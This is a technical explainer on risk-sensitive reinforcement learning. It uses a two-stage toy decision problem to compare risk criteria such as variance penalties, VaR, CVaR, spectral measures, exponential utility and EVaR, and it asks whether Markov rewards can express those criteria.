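# Risk-Sensitive Objectives in Reinforcement Learning: What Expected Reward Cannot Express

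## What expected reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and takes an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Engineers have trained programs this way to play backgammon and Go, fly helicopters acrobatically, and hold dialogues. In nearly all of this work, one way of acting counts as better than another if its total reward is higher on average.

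Expected reward does not capture how much outcomes vary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare an agent that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so a standard agent takes it, though many sensible people would prefer the certain 5. According to *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), spaceflight mission planners consider the spread and lower tail of their results as well as the mean, because one rare failure can outweigh the gains from many routine successes.

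Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning studies agents that optimise something other than expected reward. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) traces it back to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. The designer replaces the mean with a risk measure, which, as *R2L* (2025) explains, takes account of all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Where the disaster is a recognisable event, such as a crash, the designer may well be able to get a cautious agent without a risk measure, by giving a large negative reward for that event. This is harder where the disaster is a bad total made up of individually tolerable results, because there is no single event to penalise.

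### A problem with two stages

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor and a horizon (the number of decisions to make). "Markov" means the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

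A small example has all of these parts. Each run begins with a chance event that the agent cannot influence, which leads with equal probability to a "loss" state worth 0 or a "win" state worth 10. Both states lead to the same choice state. There the agent picks Safe, which gives 4 for sure, or Risky, which gives 0 or 12 with equal probability, and the run ends.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state, such as "always Safe" or "toss a coin in the choice state". A history-dependent policy may also use what happened before, such as "Risky only after a loss". An agent needs some memory to follow this last rule, because the choice state is the same after a loss as after a win.

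The return is the sum of the rewards over one run. In long problems, designers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The two-stage problem is short enough not to need discounting. A win followed by a lucky gamble has a return of 22. Because outcomes are random, each policy has a return distribution, which is the set of its possible returns and their probabilities. The expected return is the mean of this distribution. "Always Safe" has a return of 4 in half of all runs and 14 in the other half, so its expected return is 9.

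A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. A reward of 10 for being in the win state is Markov, but a bonus of 3 for choosing Safe only after a loss is not, because the choice state does not record the loss. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the restriction has a practical motive, since Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem backwards one step at a time, and so fit many existing algorithms.

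When a reward is random, Buffet and colleagues use R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s. Risky therefore has a reward of 6, and the possible rewards of 0 and 12 are lost before planning begins. An agent that maximises the mean doesn't need them, but a designer who worries about the 0 can no longer see it in R(s, a).

The opening draw and the gamble make four equally likely cases. When a policy plays Safe, there is no gamble, so the two neighbouring cases have the same return.

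| Policy | Loss, bad luck on Risky | Loss, good luck on Risky | Win, bad luck on Risky | Win, good luck on Risky | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Always Risky | 0 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| Risky only after a loss | 0 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Risky only after a win | 4 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 10 |

An agent that maximises the mean always plays Risky, because Risky adds 6 on average and Safe adds 4, regardless of earlier wins or losses.

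The two policies that gamble only some of the time both average 10 and gamble in half of their runs, but their worst outcomes differ. An agent that gambles after a loss ends with nothing in a quarter of its runs, whereas an agent that gambles after a win never ends below 4. Gambling after a win therefore has the better average over its worst quarter of runs, but it also has the larger variance and leaves the agent with only 4 in half of all runs, so it is not clearly the more cautious policy.

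Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use a similar problem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses between two actions worth 0 and 1. If the penalty on variance is heavy enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that every run totals exactly 1. A Markov policy cannot do this because it has no access to the first reward.

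### Expected return as a sum over visits

The two policies tie at 10 because they have the same visit frequencies, meaning the average number of times a policy takes each action in each state during a run. Many papers call these frequencies the policy's occupancy measure. For both "Risky only after a loss" and "Risky only after a win", they are one half for the loss state, one half for the win state, one half for Safe in the choice state and one half for Risky there.

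Visit frequencies are all that the expected return depends on, and the derivation takes two steps. Write R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and E for the mean. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the parts are correlated:

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …] = E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

Now let Pₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The mean reward at step t is the sum of Pₜ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all pairs of state and action. Collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

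expected return = Σ d(s, a) × R(s, a), where d(s, a) = P₁(s, a) + γP₂(s, a) + γ²P₃(s, a) + …

The sum runs over all pairs, and d(s, a) is the visit frequency, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. For either of the policies that gamble only some of the time, this comes to ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 10. (The start state has no reward and adds nothing.)

The formula does not depend on which visits occur in the same run. Since d is the same whether the gamble follows the loss or the win, the two policies have the same expected reward under every Markov reward function, not only the one in the example.

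Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved more generally that for any history-dependent policy there is a Markov policy with the same visit frequencies, under mild conditions that always hold when γ is below 1. When there are finitely many states and actions, this Markov policy takes each action in each state as often as the original policy took it there on average. In the two-stage problem, "Risky only after a loss" and "Risky only after a win" both give the same Markov policy, which chooses between Safe and Risky by a coin toss. This policy also averages 10, and it ends with nothing in one run in eight.

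This is a large part of why ordinary reinforcement learning is manageable. If only the mean counts, an agent gains nothing by remembering the past, so an algorithm can ignore every policy that needs memory. But Laroche and colleagues stress that policies with equal visit frequencies can still produce different runs. In their example, there is a single state in which the agent can either loop or stop. One policy loops a fixed number of times and then stops, so all of its runs have the same length. Its Markov counterpart chooses at random each time whether to loop or stop, so its runs vary in length. Suppose the fixed number is nine, there is no discounting, and each loop burns a litre of fuel. The Markov counterpart then loops with probability 9/10 each time and also burns nine litres on average, but in about 4% of its runs it burns more than thirty. An agent that maximises the mean treats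 the two policies as interchangeable, even though only the Markov one can need more fuel than a thirty-litre tank holds.

### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers regard expected return as more than a convenient score. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis, that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) compare the hypothesis to the Church–Turing thesis in the theory of computation, as a commitment that researchers make before the science starts. They concede that "dogma" is a harsh word for something Sutton offered as a hypothesis, and they credit the hypothesis with seeding many of the field's best-known results.

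The phrase "well thought of" is vague, so Bowling and colleagues defined it more precisely. In their definition, a reward function captures a person's preferences among policies if the expected sums of reward rank the policies in the same order. They proved that a Markov reward can do this exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one step to the next. Their theorem allows the discount to vary between transitions.

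Abel and Ho make a related point with an analogy from linguistics. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own; it is notation for a preference among ways of behaving. On this view, risk tests whether the notation can express enough preferences when rewards are evaluated by their expectation.

In a single decision, changing the reward is enough to make the agent cautious. If the reward in Skalse and Abate's gamble is the square root of the amount earned, the sure 5 becomes 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66, so an agent that maximises expected reward now keeps the sure 5. This method fails over several steps because the rewards arrive one at a time, while the caution concerns their total. After a win of 10 and a gamble that pays 12, the square root of the total is √22, or about 4.7, but the square roots of the two amounts add up to about 6.6. The right reward for the 12 depends on whether a 10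 came before it, and in the choice state a Markov reward cannot take that into account.

Sutton's wording of the reward hypothesis does not require the reward to be Markov. If the reward may depend on the whole run, the designer can, for example, give nothing until the end and then give the square root of the total original reward. This method can express any criterion that averages a fixed function of the return. It cannot express a variance penalty or an average over the worst outcomes, because neither has that form.

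### The decisions a designer has to make

A designer who wants a risk-sensitive agent therefore faces a series of decisions, roughly in this order.

1. Choose the criterion. *Beyond Expectation* lists the usual candidates, among them the variance, value-at-risk (a low quantile of the return), conditional value-at-risk (the average over the worst outcomes) and exponential utility.

2. Find out whether some Markov reward ranks the policies as the criterion does. If one exists, standard algorithms will do and the remaining technical work is mostly unnecessary.

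3. Decide whether to apply the criterion once, to the total return, or afresh at every step. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) refers to these as static and nested risk measures. The answer affects whether dynamic programming still works.

4. Decide what the agent may remember. Often the reward collected so far is enough: an agent that enters the choice state with "10 so far" on its record can gamble only after a win without remembering anything else.

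5. Pick a learning method. In distributional reinforcement learning, for example, the agent learns the return distribution itself, and the designer can then apply a risk preference to it.

6. Make sure that training contains enough of the bad outcomes, and check the tail of the finished agent's results as well as their mean. If a failure happens once in a thousand runs, a test of a thousand runs has a better than one-in-three chance of missing it altogether.

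7. Settle what the return is supposed to count. Money, computing power, points in a game and harm to bystanders are different quantities, and an agent that is cautious about one of them may be reckless with the others.

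## Choosing a risk criterion

A risk criterion turns a policy's return distribution into a single score, which a designer can use to rank policies. In the formulas below, G is the return, measured as a gain, and a higher score is better. Many papers use costs instead, which puts bad outcomes in the upper tail and changes some signs.

### The variance penalty

The simplest correction to the mean is to subtract a multiple of the variance:

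score = E[G] − k × Var[G]

The variance is the average squared distance between the return and its mean, and k sets the weight on the variance. Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, traces the approach to the economist Harry Markowitz's 1952 work.

In the two-stage problem, the variances are 25 for "Always Safe", 61 for "Always Risky", 34 for "Risky only after a loss" and 54 for "Risky only after a win". With k = 0.1, the scores are 6.5, 4.9, 6.6 and 4.6, so "Risky only after a loss" is narrowly the best. A lucky gamble after a loss brings the total to 12, close to the 14 from a win followed by Safe, which keeps the variance down. The best of the four policies changes to "Always Risky" when k is below about 0.04 and to "Always Safe" when k is above about 0.11.

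A variance penalty makes sense when fluctuation is itself harmful. Xia applies one to wind power with energy storage, because an uneven supply endangers the grid. But Xia penalises the variance of individual rewards around their long-run average, not the variance of the return. If a plant's output alternates between 0 and 10 every hour, its daily total never changes, so the return has no variance even though the hourly output swings widely.

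In most other problems, squaring is a drawback because an unusually good result raises the variance as much as an equally unusual bad one. "Risky only after a win" never ends below 4, yet it ranks last at k = 0.1. Two thirds of its variance comes from the lucky outcome of 22.

A variance penalty can make an agent choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose the agent scores each option by its mean minus k times its variance, with k = 0.5. A sure 0 scores 0. An even chance of 0 or 10 has mean 5 and variance 25, so it scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, and the agent chooses the sure 0. A smaller k only raises the prize at which this happens. An even chance of 0 or x has mean x/2 and variance x²/4, so its score is negative whenever x is above 2/k. At k = 0.1, the agent still refuses an even chance of 0 or any prize above 20.

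*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example with two robot controllers and four equally likely disturbances. Across the four disturbances, the first controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. A robot that minimizes mean cost plus variance, with a weight of 1 on the variance, picks the second controller, because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it increases the mean.

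### Thresholds and value-at-risk

Designers can often name a minimum return T that the agent must reach, and the natural score is then the probability of reaching it, P(G ≥ T). This criterion is easy to explain, and it is enough when the danger is a yes-or-no event such as a collision. However, the best policy depends heavily on T, and a high threshold can make an agent reckless. If the agent in the two-stage problem needs 4, "Always Safe" and "Risky only after a win" are both certain to reach it. If it needs 12, "Risky only after a loss" is best, with a 75% chance. If it needs 20, it can succeed only by gambling after a win, so any policy that never does so scores zero.

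Value-at-risk (VaR) fixes the probability and asks for the threshold. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, illustrate the relation with a farmer who fears a poor harvest. The farmer can ask for the chance of a yield below two tons, or for the yield that is 90% certain. The second answer is the VaR at a = 0.1. In general,

VaR at level a = the smallest x for which P(G ≤ x) ≥ a

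At a = 0.3 the four policies score 4, 10, 12 and 4, in the same order as before. Definitions differ when a falls exactly on a jump in the distribution. For "Risky only after a loss" at a = ½, Marthe and colleagues' definition gives 12, whereas the one in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives 14.

The serious defect of VaR is that it does not depend on how bad the tail is. "Risky only after a loss" would still score 12 at a = 0.3 if its worst quarter of runs ended at minus a million instead of 0. Majumdar and Pavone compare two options, each with three possible costs that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The costs are 1, 2 and 3 for the first option and 1, 1.99 and ten billion for the second. A robot that uses VaR at level 0.3 chooses the second, accepting a one-in-five chance of a ten-billion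 cost to lower its VaR by 0.01. Threshold probabilities have the same defect, since narrowly missing the threshold and missing it catastrophically both count as failures.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the whole tail up to level a:

CVaR at level a = (1/a) × ∫₀ᵃ (VaR at level u) du

The average over the worst fraction a of outcomes is the overall mean at a = 1 and approaches the worst case as a approaches 0. With a finite list of outcomes, the worst fraction may include only part of one outcome. The worst 30% of runs under "Risky only after a loss" consists of the 25% that end at 0 and another 5% that end at 12, so the average is 0.05 × 12 / 0.3 = 2. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to such cases, which are common because many models use scenarios and finite samples.

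At a = ½ the four policies score 4, 5, 6 and 4, so "Risky only after a loss" is the best policy under CVaR, as it is under the variance penalty. At a = ¼ the scores are 4, 0, 0 and 4, and that policy ties for last. Below a = 3/8, the best policies are the two that never end under 4. Between 3/8 and 7/8 it is best to gamble only after a loss, and above 7/8 it is best to gamble always. A designer who uses CVaR therefore also has to choose the level.

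Two other formulas give the same number. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, supplied the first, which in terms of gains reads

CVaR at level a = maximum over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / a }

Here b is a trial value for the quantile, and max(b − G, 0) is the amount by which the return falls short of it. As b rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second subtracts at rate P(G < b)/a. These rates balance when the probability of falling short equals a, so the best b is the VaR, and the formula then gives the mean of the tail. For "Risky only after a loss" at a = ½, setting b = 12 gives a shortfall of 12 in a quarter of runs, or 3 on average, and 12 − 3/½ = 6, as before. With b = 14 the average shortfall is 4, and 14 − 4/½ is also 6. Setting b = 10 gives 5, and b = 16 gives 4. Every b from 12 to 14 gives the maximum, and these two endpoints are the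 candidate values of the VaR. The formula is useful because, once b is fixed, it is just the average of a fixed function of the return.

In the second formula, Hau and colleagues write CVaR as the lowest mean that an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if no outcome may become more than 1/a times as likely as before. At a = ½, the probability of each of the four equally likely cases may rise from a quarter to as much as a half. The opponent does most damage to "Risky only after a loss" by putting half of the probability on 0 and half on 12, which again gives a mean of 6. CVaR therefore also offers some protection against errors in the probabilities.

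CVaR has become standard in finance. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international guidelines for bank supervision, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk. CVaR's main weakness as an objective is that it doesn't depend on how large the outcomes above its level are. "Always Safe" and "Risky only after a win" tie at both ½ and ¼, although the second has the higher mean, and they would still tie if the lucky 22 were 2,200.

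### Weighting all the quantiles

Spectral risk measures remove this restriction by giving a weight to every part of the distribution:

spectral score = ∫₀¹ (VaR at level u) × φ(u) du

In a spectral risk measure, the weights φ(u) must be nonnegative, average 1, and never increase as u goes from the worst outcomes to the best. Constant weights give the mean, and weights of 1/a up to level a and 0 beyond it give CVaR. Moghimi and Ku (2025) point out in *Beyond CVaR* that any spectral measure is also a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and it may be easier to design one that way.

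Suppose a designer scores each policy by half its mean plus half its CVaR at ¼. Each run in the worst quarter then has a weight of 2.5, and every other run has a weight of 0.5. The four policies score 6.5, 5.5, 5 and 7, so "Risky only after a win" comes first. The CVaR term rules out the policies that can end at 0, and the mean breaks the tie between the rest.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) lists a smoother alternative, the dual power measure, with weights φ(u) = n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. When n is a whole number, the score is the expected worst result of n independent runs. For n = 2, the policies score 6.5, 6.75, 7.25 and 6.25, so gambling only after a loss is best. For n = 4, "Always Safe" is best. Someone who plans to deploy an agent four times and judge it by its worst result can use the weights for n = 4.

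Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) use a still broader family of criteria in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*. They pass the return through a utility function and then weight the outcomes by rank, without requiring that bad outcomes count more. They tried several weightings in six Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots navigate around obstacles. In these tasks, moderately pessimistic weightings reduced accident penalties and also raised the total reward. The paper's explanation is that a moderately pessimistic agent explores more and keeps working on the situations it handles badly.

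### Exponential utility

Expected utility averages a fixed function of the return. The choice with the most convenient mathematics is exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−Lx), where a larger L means more aversion to risk. Its average is hard to interpret, so papers usually convert it into the certain amount that the agent would value equally:

score = −(1/L) × log E[exp(−LG)]

As L approaches 0, the score approaches the mean, and as L grows, it approaches the worst case. *Deep Hedging* (2022), which trains agents to manage portfolios, interprets the negative of the score as the cash someone would have to add to a position to make it acceptable.

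If the return has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, then E[exp(−LG)] = exp(−Lm + L²v/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −L leaves

score = m − (L/2) × v

which is exactly a variance penalty with k = L/2. The factor ½ matters when converting between the two: k = 0.1 corresponds to L = 0.2.

The equivalence does not hold in the two-stage problem, where the returns are far from normal. With L = 0.2 the four policies score about 6.8, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.7, so "Always Safe" now comes first, and "Risky only after a win" moves from last place to second. *Beyond Expectation* gives the expansion that accounts for most of the change. The term after the variance is L²/6 times the third cumulant, which for any distribution is the average cubed deviation from the mean. This term is positive when the large deviations are mainly above the mean. It adds about 2.2 to the score for gambling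 after a win and subtracts about 1.4 from the score for gambling after a loss. Exponential utility therefore distinguishes a lucky 22 from an unlucky 0, and because u always increases with the return, adding a chance of gain with no risk of loss never lowers a policy's score.

Under the exponential criterion, an earlier win cannot change which option is better, because adding 10 to both options multiplies both averages of exp(−LG) by the same number. This may or may not be desirable. "Always Risky" is the best policy when L is below about 0.12, and "Always Safe" is best when L is above it. The two policies that react to the opening draw are never strictly best.

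### Entropic value-at-risk

Exponential utility is convenient, but L is hard to interpret, whereas the level a of a VaR or CVaR is a plain probability. In 2012 Ahmadi-Javid, in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, combined the two in a measure known as EVaR. The starting point is Chernoff's inequality, which bounds a tail probability for any positive L:

P(G ≤ x) ≤ exp(Lx) × E[exp(−LG)]

Set the right-hand side equal to a and solve for x. The solution is the exponential-utility score plus (log a)/L, and the return falls to this level or below with probability at most a. Each L gives a different guarantee, and EVaR is the highest of them:

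EVaR at level a = supremum over L > 0 of { −(1/L) × log E[exp(−LG)] + (log a)/L }

The supremum is the maximum, or the limit if no single L attains it. The bound is usually loose, so EVaR is usually more pessimistic than CVaR at the same level, and CVaR is never above VaR. At a = ½, the policies have EVaRs of 4, 2.4, 2.5 and 4, and CVaRs of 4, 5, 6 and 4.

EVaR also has a worst-case form, in which the opponent may choose any distribution whose relative entropy from the true one is at most −log a. This bound limits the overall departure from the true distribution, so the opponent can concentrate on a single outcome. Against "Risky only after a loss" at a = ½, the opponent can raise the probability of ending at 0 from 25% to about 81%, compared with 50% under CVaR.

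Ahmadi-Javid showed that a broad class of optimisation problems can be solved efficiently with EVaR but is intractable with CVaR. *Portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2019) adds that EVaR is strictly monotone for continuous distributions, so an improvement anywhere in the distribution raises the score. CVaR lacks this property, and EVaR can lose it when outcomes are discrete. For example, "Always Safe" ends at its lowest value, 4, in half of all runs, so its EVaR at ½ is 4 no matter how good the other half is.

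The criteria rank the four policies as follows.

| Criterion | Always Safe | Always Risky | Risky only after a loss | Risky only after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Probability of at least 12 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| VaR, a = 0.3 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| CVaR, a = ½ | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| CVaR, a = ¼ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at ¼ | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 7 |
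| Dual power, n = 2 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 7.25 | 6.25 |
| Exponential utility, L = 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| EVaR, a = ½ | 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4 |

### The coherence axioms

Each of the four policies comes first, or ties for first, somewhere in this table, so the examples alone cannot settle the choice. Another approach is to ask which general properties a sensible criterion should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four for financial risk, and a measure that has all four is "coherent". For scores ρ on gains they are:

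- Monotonicity: if G is at least as high as H in every case, then ρ(G) ≥ ρ(H).
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount c raises the score by c, so ρ(G + c) = ρ(G) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all gains by a positive number c multiplies the score by c, so ρ(cG) = cρ(G).
- Diversification: ρ(G + H) ≥ ρ(G) + ρ(H). (For costs the inequality points the other way, and its usual name is subadditivity.)

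Majumdar and Pavone motivate the axioms with an imaginary agency that demands a deposit before anyone may operate a robot. If one robot's costs are higher than another's in every case, its deposit should not be smaller. A fixed extra cost should raise the deposit by the same amount, and a change of currency should only convert it. The deposit for two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

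| Criterion | Monotone | Translation invariant | Homogeneous | Diversification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance penalty | no | yes | no | no |
| Threshold probability | yes | no | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR and other spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility (as a certain amount) | yes | yes | no | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

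Majumdar and Pavone's table lists the variance-penalized mean as not translation invariant. This appears to be a mistake, since adding a constant to every outcome raises the mean by that constant and does not change the variance.

VaR fails on diversification because it ignores losses with probability below a. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of crashing, with a return of −100 for a crash and 0 otherwise. At a = 0.05, each robot alone has a VaR of 0. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one crash, so the VaR of the pair is −100. An operator who used VaR to evaluate each robot separately would conclude that the fleet carries no risk.

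With exponential utility, rescaling the rewards can change which policy is best. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exponential utility, unlike CVaR, is not coherent. In the two-stage problem with L = 0.1, the best policy is "Always Risky", but if every reward doubles and L stays the same, the best policy becomes "Always Safe". Marthe and colleagues consider this sensitivity to scale a problem in finance, where people change currencies, and a milder one in reinforcement learning, where designers normally rescale rewards anyway.

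How much this counts against exponential utility depends on what the doubling represents. If it is only a change of units, the designer can halve L to compensate. If the stakes have really doubled, more caution may be reasonable, since a company that can absorb one loss might be bankrupted by a loss ten times as large. Diversification is also open to question. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it applies to low-level control, such as a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because the robot cannot perform the two tasks separately. Monotonicity is much harder to give up, and the variance penalty is the only criterion in the table that lacks it.

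Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms: policies with the same return distribution must have the same score, and diversification brings no benefit when two gains always rise and fall together. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs, also known as spectral measures. Majumdar and Pavone call these "distortion risk metrics", whereas *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "distortion" for a wider class and calls these "coherent distortion" measures. EVaR is coherent but not spectral.

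### Settling on a criterion and a level

For most safety problems, a spectral measure is a good default. It is monotone, takes into account how bad the tail is, and lets a designer keep some weight on ordinary results. Moghimi and Ku recommend the family for this flexibility, and in their experiments agents trained on spectral objectives outperformed both risk-neutral agents and existing risk-sensitive ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies spectral measures to training from human feedback, weighting high costs according to the application's risk tolerance. Other criteria are sometimes better. A threshold probability is simpler if the danger is a single yes-or-no event, a variance penalty fits if the goal is steadiness, and exponential utility is far easier to optimise over many steps. Exponential utility also satisfies independence, the axiom that a preference between two lotteries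 does not change when both are mixed with a third, which CVaR and the variance penalty can violate.

The designer should choose the CVaR level with a specific disaster in mind. An outcome wholly within the worst fraction a counts 1/a times as heavily in the CVaR as in the mean. Suppose one run in 200 loses 1,000 and all others end at 0. The mean is −5, the CVaR at 5% is −100 and the CVaR at 0.5% is −1,000. At 5%, the agent would accept this risk in exchange for a sure gain of a little over 100 in every run. If that gain seems too small to justify the risk, the level is too high. Working through a few such trades is more informative than picking 5% out of habit, but it requires rewards in units that people can judge, which is why Majumdar and Pavone insist on money. They also suggest inferring the risk measure from the choices people make in the same kind of task.

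For exponential utility, *Beyond Expectation* proposes first training an ordinary agent and estimating the mean and variance of its return. The procedure then sets L = p × |mean| / variance, with p between 0 and 1 for a risk-averse agent, and checks that the third and fourth cumulants do not outweigh the variance term. At p = 1, the variance term removes half of a positive mean, and L for "Always Risky" is 11/61, or about 0.18. The rule is flawed because it depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. A bonus of 100 in every run would leave the decision problem unchanged but raise L to 1.8.

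Even a carefully chosen coefficient may not have the expected effect after training. *Beyond Expectation* trained trading agents on share prices from 2013 to 2019, used 2020 to choose the coefficient L, and tested the agents on 2021 to 2023. The three risk-averse settings gained between 22% and 46%, while the neutral and risk-seeking ones lost between 50% and 90%. But the most cautious setting, L = 0.1, had the largest fall from a peak of the three risk-averse settings, at 25%, compared with 13% at L = 0.05 and 23% at L = 0.01. An agent trained on CVaR gained 47%, and its largest fall was 19%.

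Marthe and colleagues avoid choosing L in advance. They prove that the best policy for exponential utility changes at only finitely many values of L, and they compute all of these policies efficiently. The designer can then choose among them by whichever criterion is easiest to defend, such as CVaR or the chance of exceeding a threshold. The two-stage problem yields just two policies, "Always Risky" up to L ≈ 0.12 and "Always Safe" beyond. "Always Risky" has the higher CVaR at ½, with a score of 5, but "Risky only after a loss", which is not one of the two, would score 6.

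## Testing whether a reward function can express the criterion

Once a designer has chosen a criterion, the next step is to find out whether some Markov reward can express it. The answer depends on what "express" means.

### What "express" can mean

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has to turn a task into a reward function for Bob, a learning agent that maximises expected reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of individual runs. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all share the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses an ordering if the returns follow that ordering.

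The easiest case is a single acceptable policy. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any deterministic Markov policy the best one by giving a reward of 0 for the policy's own action in each state and −1 for any other action. A designer who already knows which cautious policy of this kind they want can therefore write a reward for it. Abel and colleagues give an example in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent's moves slip sideways 35% of the time. They specified two very cautious policies, under which the agent never heads forward next to the fire but chooses a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it on. Their algorithm found a Markov reward that makes exactly these two policies the best, and a standard learning method quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the same method learned slightly different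 behaviour.

A designer who has a criterion but no policy needs more than this, because they will use the reward to find the policy. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies as the criterion does. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) applies the same standard to 17 ways of specifying an objective.

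### Two policies that no Markov reward can separate

The two-stage problem shows that some criteria fail this test. "Risky only after a loss" and "Risky only after a win" have the same visit frequencies, so every Markov reward with a fixed discount gives them equal scores. But their variances are 34 and 54, and their CVaRs at ½ are 6 and 4. No such reward can therefore rank policies the way CVaR at ½ does, or the way a variance penalty does for any value of k.

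A Markov reward also cannot make the best policy the only optimal one. "Risky only after a loss" is the best of the four policies under CVaR at ½ and under the variance penalty with k = 0.1. Its visit frequencies lie exactly halfway between those of "Always Safe" and "Always Risky", so under any Markov reward its expected return is the average of theirs and cannot exceed both. It can be among the best only if Safe and Risky are worth the same in the choice state, in which case every policy ties.

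A Markov policy cannot match the scores of "Risky only after a loss" either. Suppose the agent plays Risky with probability q, regardless of the opening draw. Its CVaR at ½ is 4 + q, which is at most 5, compared with 6 for "Risky only after a loss". Its variance-penalised score is 6.5 − 2q + 0.4q², which peaks at 6.5 when q = 0, compared with 6.6.

If the designer compares only Markov policies, an ordinary reward happens to work in both of these cases. The CVaR rises with q, just as the mean does, so the original reward ranks the Markov policies correctly. For the variance penalty, any reward that gives a higher value to Safe than to Risky works. With k = 0.056, however, no Markov reward can correctly rank even three policies. "Always Safe" scores 7.60, "Always Risky" scores 7.58, and tossing a coin between Safe and Risky scores 7.54, but under any Markov reward the coin toss's value is halfway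 between the other two.

Abel and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm that treats the rewards as unknowns. Each policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards weighted by the policy's visit frequencies, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. A linear-programming solver finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, or shows that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In the two-stage problem, let s and r be the rewards of Safe and Risky. "Risky only after a loss" beats "Always Safe" only if r > s, and it beats "Always Risky" only if s > r, so no rewards satisfy both requirements. The published algorithm covers deterministic Markov policies, but a designer can write the same kind of inequalities for any list of policies with known visit frequencies.

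Reward functions often fail to express a criterion even when it doesn't involve risk. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of these optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states. "Risky only after a loss" has a similar structure because it pairs different actions with different pasts.

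### Curved functions of the return

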